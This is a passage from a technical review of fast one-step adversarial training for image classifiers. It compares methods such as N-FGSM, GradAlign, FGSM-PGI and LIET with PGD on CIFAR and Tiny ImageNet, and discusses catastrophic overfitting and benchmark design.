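With a budget of 8, a pixel value can therefore change by as much as 24. Clipping would undo much of the step. If the noise moves a value by 12 and the step adds 8, clipping reduces the total change from 20 to 8, the same as clipping the noise alone. If the noise is independent of the gradient's sign, clipping halves the average effect of the step. In tests at 8/255, clipping lowered robust accuracy, and lowered it more as the noise increased.

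The larger noise keeps training stable without clipping, which is further evidence that noise does more than shorten the perturbation. N-FGSM's perturbations are larger than those of random-start FGSM, with a root-mean-square size of about 1.5ε per pixel value compared with 0.9ε. De Jorge's group found that the loss surface stayed smooth to the end of training, so strong noise may indirectly make the loss more linear.

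GradAlign, the remedy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, does this directly. It adds a penalty to the training loss for gradients that disagree at nearby points:

λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y), ∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

Here η is a random point within the budget and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when both gradients point the same way, whatever their lengths. With GradAlign, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 did not collapse even at a budget of 32/255, and it remained stable in a separate test of up to 200 epochs. The penalty also stopped two-step PGD (PGD-2) training from collapsing at 16/255 and produced a more robust model.

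GradAlign training took about three times as long as training with FGSM alone, because reducing its penalty requires differentiating a gradient. N-FGSM matched or exceeded GradAlign's robustness under PGD-50 on three datasets in about a third of the training time.

### Starting from an earlier perturbation

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared how often different training attacks fooled the model in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*. The success rate dropped sharply around epoch 20 for plain FGSM and around epoch 74 for random-start FGSM, and in both cases the model's robustness collapsed at the same time. PGD-2 kept fooling the model on some images through all 110 epochs. They concluded that a better starting point could prevent the collapse, and looked for one that needs no extra gradient computation.

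Their method, FGSM-PGI, reuses old perturbations. In its simplest form, it stores the perturbation of each image and starts from it in the next epoch:

δ_new = clip( δ_old + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ_old, y)), −ε, ε )

The strongest version also accumulates gradient signs from all earlier epochs to choose the starting point. A version that uses fewer resources takes the perturbations from the previous batch, which belong to other images. All versions add a penalty on the squared distance between the model's outputs at the start and end of the step, which encourages the outputs to change smoothly.

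The table separates the effects of the start and the penalty for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It gives AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint and then at the end of training.

| Starting point | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.07% / 0.00% | 46.80% / 46.80% |
| Previous batch | 43.30% / 42.08% | 47.47% / 47.17% |
| Previous epoch | 43.39% / 42.84% | 47.94% / 46.83% |
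| All earlier epochs | 43.99% / 43.26% | 49.00% / 49.00% |

Either change alone prevented the collapse. Replacing a random start with the best one added 2.2 points when the penalty was used, while adding the penalty to the best start added 5.0 points. Much of FGSM-PGI's strength therefore comes from the training loss rather than the attack. The penalty raised training time from 51 to 73 minutes, compared with 265 minutes for PGD-10 training, which reached 48.68%.

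### Removing label information

LIET targets label leaking, in which the model uses the perturbation to predict the correct class. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, found that after robustness collapses, some perturbations carry this class information to unrelated images. Adding one makes the model much more likely to predict the intended class. In their runs, the measure of this transfer rose gradually, then jumped when robustness collapsed.

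LIET tries to keep the information out of the training attack:

1. For each class, compute an FGSM perturbation on a plain grey image. The image has no content, so the resulting pattern reflects only the class.
2. For each training image, add or subtract the pattern for its class, with equal probability.
3. Compute the gradient at that point and apply the resulting FGSM step to the original image.
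4. Train on the attacked image, with a penalty if the model's predictions differ from those for the clean image.

The method recomputes the patterns every 10 batches on CIFAR-10 and replaces some of their entries with random values. It also smooths the labels, which leaves less label information to learn.

In the FGSM-PGI table, without the penalty, starting from other images' perturbations worked almost as well (43.30%) as starting from the image's own perturbation from the previous epoch (43.39%). A useful starting perturbation apparently doesn't have to be specific to the image. Transfer of perturbations between images may explain this odd result.

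### Is PGD-2 a one-step attack?

PGD-2 takes one sign step to a perturbation δ₁, then a second sign step from δ₁. As Jia and colleagues point out, this is FGSM started from an FGSM perturbation, although the steps are usually shorter. FGSM-PGI saves a gradient computation by replacing δ₁ with a perturbation stored from the previous epoch. That perturbation was itself produced by a gradient step from the one stored an epoch earlier, so after ten epochs it has had ten steps, each computed with different weights. FGSM-PGI can therefore be read as a long PGD attack spread over many epochs, at least when it reuses each image's own perturbations.

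The same group's FGSM-SDI makes the distinction even less clear. It computes the sign of the gradient at the clean image, then gives the image and the sign to a small network, which produces the starting point for a second FGSM step. Its designers class it as a fast FGSM method, but it computes as many image gradients per example as PGD-2. *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* reports that it reached 48.50% accuracy under AutoAttack after 83 minutes of training, while PGD-2 reached 44.47% in 77 minutes and PGD-4 reached 45.11% in 119. Accuracy was 44.26%, about the same as PGD-2, when the small network received only the sign, and training collapsed when it received only the clean image.

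The number of steps is therefore a poor predictor of compute use or robustness. A one-step method may compute extra gradients, store old ones or add terms to the loss, so training time and memory use are better measures of its efficiency.

### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao built the FastAT Benchmark because earlier papers had used different networks, schedules and training data. They reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained each for 100 epochs with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and batch size, on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a PreActResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet. They allowed no extra training data, applied label smoothing to every method and averaged three runs. The table shows clean accuracy, AutoAttack accuracy and training time in seconds, all at 8/255.

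| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.17% / 37.28%, 1,996 | 39.50% / 16.62%, 2,072 | 39.99% / 14.87%, 8,109 |
| Random-start FGSM | 77.66% / 43.09%, 1,902 | 49.00% / 21.42%, 2,066 | 43.91% / 16.33%, 8,129 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% / 47.77%, 1,941 | 53.22% / 24.86%, 2,063 | 47.50% / 18.79%, 8,163 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% / 47.99%, 5,612 | 54.61% / 25.37%, 5,613 | 45.43% / 17.87%, 35,944 |
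| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% / 49.89%, 2,647 | 56.61% / 26.29%, 2,657 | 47.89% / 19.55%, 11,200 |
| LIET | 80.68% / 49.99%, 2,605 | 50.47% / 26.64%, 2,344 | 44.80% / 19.88%, 11,463 |
| PGD | 85.35% / 44.33%, 6,954 | 59.11% / 21.44%, 6,724 | 51.37% / 17.04%, 28,575 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% / 50.49%, 7,027 | 57.62% / 26.90%, 7,015 | 48.07% / 19.77%, 28,573 |

LIET came within half a point of averaged PGD's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and within 0.3 points on CIFAR-100, and took 37% and 33% as long. On Tiny ImageNet it was 0.1 points ahead, which is less than the variation between runs. But averaged PGD had higher clean accuracy on all three datasets, by 1.7, 7.2 and 3.3 points. FGSM-PGI kept more clean accuracy than LIET on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, but it needed 18.57 GB of memory on Tiny ImageNet, about four times as much as the other methods in the table apart from GradAlign. GradAlign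 was slower than PGD on Tiny ImageNet.

The PGD row without weight averaging is a misleading baseline for the one-step methods. Pan and Yao describe averaging as part of the common settings, yet list PGD both with and without it. Comparing the one-step rows with unaveraged PGD would attribute to the attack a gain that comes from averaging. The unaveraged PGD result is also weak. Jia's group obtained 48.68% with PGD-10 and early stopping on the same type of network, 4.4 points more than unaveraged PGD in the benchmark.

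Even averaged PGD isn't the strongest multi-step training available. FGSM-PGI and LIET penalise differences between the model's outputs at nearby points, but the PGD baselines don't. TRADES, which adds a similar penalty to multi-step training, isn't in the benchmark. Because the methods compared differ in more than the number of attack steps, the benchmark can't isolate what the extra PGD steps contribute.

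LIET's narrow deficit on CIFAR-10 also depends on testing with AutoAttack. Under PGD-50, it beat averaged PGD by 1.8 points, 55.97% to 54.17%.

Shared settings can also suit some methods better than others. NuAT, which penalises output differences across a whole batch, scored 50.10% on CIFAR-10, slightly more than LIET, but only 10.20% on Tiny ImageNet. In earlier tests by Pan, Tang and colleagues, it reached 19.55% on Tiny ImageNet.

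### How the best checkpoint hides a collapse

When Pan retrained plain FGSM with the benchmark's settings, all three runs collapsed by epoch 21. In the benchmark itself, plain FGSM's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied by only 0.30 points (one standard deviation) over three runs. The collapse doesn't show there because the benchmark tests the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, and because averaged weights can stay robust after the current weights have collapsed. The 37.28% is therefore the best result that averaging and checkpoint selection could get from a failed run. The random-start run in the FGSM-PGI table has the same gap between its best and last checkpoints.

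Checkpoint selection is a reasonable way to get a usable model, but it makes an unstable method look stable but weak. It can also pick a collapsed model if gradient masking makes that model appear robust to the attack used for selection. Pan, Tang and colleagues used the same selection rule, and their plain FGSM models had 90.98% clean accuracy, 38.66% under PGD-10 and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

Something similar probably happened to ELLE, a one-step method that encourages a locally linear loss. Its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 32.46%, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those figures.

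### Larger budgets, larger networks and other attacks

Pan, Tang and colleagues also trained and tested models at 16/255, where one-step training is much harder to stabilise. The table gives clean and AutoAttack accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Method | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 78.79% / 47.97% | 63.09% / 22.50% |
| GradAlign | 78.69% / 47.99% | 46.93% / 15.43% |
| FGSM-PGI | 80.32% / 49.73% | 88.06% / 0.11% |
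| LIET | 80.61% / 50.01% | 52.72% / 25.22% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.00% / 50.26% | 71.10% / 25.09% |

FGSM-PGI nearly matched PGD at the smaller budget but collapsed completely at the larger one. The researchers had retuned LIET for the larger budget and removed its clipping, as in N-FGSM, so FGSM-PGI might also do better with different settings. GradAlign's results varied widely between runs, though they were stable in the original 30-epoch experiments.

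LIET matched averaged PGD in robustness at 16/255, but its clean accuracy was 18 points lower. On CIFAR-100 at the same budget, it trailed PGD by 0.6 points in AutoAttack accuracy and almost 11 points in clean accuracy. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also identifies the loss of clean accuracy as a problem that worsens with the budget. PGD still produces a considerably better model for users who need a large budget.

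One-step methods can fail on a larger network even at 8/255. In single runs with a Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, FGSM-PGI's accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 1.54%, while LIET reached 27.33% and N-FGSM 27.17%. FGSM-PGI reached 52.99% with the same network on CIFAR-10, so one successful test is weak evidence that the method will be stable elsewhere.

Multi-step training also keeps an advantage against sparse attacks, which can change only a few pixels but by any amount. Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training Against l₀ Bounded Perturbations*, found that the loss surface is rougher under this limit and that this makes collapse worse. Soft labels and a loss that balances clean and robust accuracy prevented collapse and narrowed the gap to multi-step training, but did not close it.

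### Resetting the weights to their average

Since averaged weights often stay robust through a collapse, Pan tried using them to repair the model. After every epoch, the method measures the current weights' PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. If the accuracy is more than eight points below its best value so far, the method replaces the weights with their running average and continues training. It allows at most five resets and leaves at least three epochs between them.

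Pan chose eight points because healthy runs never fell more than 6.5 points below their best, while the first bad epoch of every observed collapse was at least 9.6 points below. The margin for error is small. On one CIFAR-10 run, a threshold of eight gave a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%. A threshold of ten delayed the reset by one epoch, but by then the average had also deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%.

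The reset works together with a new one-step training method. The model trains on the ordinary classification loss for clean images, plus two penalties on the difference between its outputs for clean and attacked images. One penalty applies to each image and the other to the batch as a whole. The table compares AutoAttack accuracies, and its LIET and PGD figures come from the benchmark.

| Dataset | Runs with Pan's method | Pan's method | LIET | PGD with weight averaging |
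|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 50.45% | 49.99% | 50.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 27.15% | 26.64% | 26.90% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3 | 20.47% | 19.88% | 19.77% |

A run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest of the faster one-step methods and about two hours for PGD. On CIFAR-10, mean clean accuracy was 79.7%, 2.7 points below averaged PGD.

The reset contributed only to the CIFAR-10 result. Without it, two of the four runs collapsed to about 7.5%, and the other two did as well as the runs with the reset. No reset occurred in the reported CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet runs, so those scores are due to the new training loss. That loss needs careful tuning. The batch-wide penalty that worked on CIFAR-10 gave only 11.20% on CIFAR-100 at the same strength. Pan tried many settings on CIFAR-100 and reported their AutoAttack scores. If those scores guided the choice of settings,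 part of the 0.25-point lead over PGD may come from picking the best of many results.

There were also too few runs to rule out further collapses. If each run had a 53% chance of collapsing, four runs in a row would still succeed about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Pan acknowledges this limit. In a run without the reset, one collapse went unnoticed because accuracy on the held-out images stayed high. Pan is also an author of both LIET and the benchmark, so tests by other groups would be especially useful.

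In plain FGSM training, where the running average of the weights also loses robustness, resetting to that average reached only 38.34%, about the same as the benchmark's best checkpoint. When Pan removed the limit on resets, the method reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs. In Li and colleagues' experiments, short periods of PGD restored such models, so PGD can help when there is no stable average to return to.

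Even a successful reset depends on a multi-step attack, because the method uses PGD-10 to determine when to reset. The benchmark also uses PGD to select checkpoints. The newest one-step methods therefore still use PGD during training, though not to compute the weight updates.

### What is left for mixing?

Doubts about mixing go back to 2020, when Andriushchenko and Flammarion judged the existing combinations of FGSM and PGD inconclusive, partly because of the computation they required. Later schedules needed much less computation, but the new one-step methods have raised the standard that a mixed schedule has to meet.

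At 8/255, a mixed schedule that only matched the robustness of averaged PGD would gain at most half a point over LIET under AutoAttack, and nothing over Pan's method on the two harder datasets. It could gain more in clean accuracy, where averaged PGD leads LIET by up to seven points at 8/255 and by 18 points on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. No mixed schedule has yet been shown to keep that advantage.

One-step methods have no clear speed advantage over the best mixed schedule, FastAdvW, which uses PGD only in its last few epochs. FastAdvW took about a quarter as long as constant PGD. Among the one-step methods, LIET took about 28% as long as averaged PGD in its developers' tests and 33% to 40% as long in the benchmark, and Pan's method takes about half as long. These ratios come from different implementations, so the comparison is rough.

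Robustness is harder to compare because FastAdvW has no AutoAttack results and was trained without the benchmark's weight averaging and label smoothing. The benchmark also includes no method that alternates between FGSM and PGD. It covers plain and random-start FGSM, other one-step methods, free adversarial training, and PGD with and without averaging. The methods it labels "hybrid" combine only one-step ideas.

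The two approaches can also be combined. GradAlign already improved PGD-2, and a mixed schedule could use an output penalty or weight averaging. A fair test would add these to FastAdvW and compare the result with LIET and averaged PGD on the same network, at both 8/255 and 16/255.
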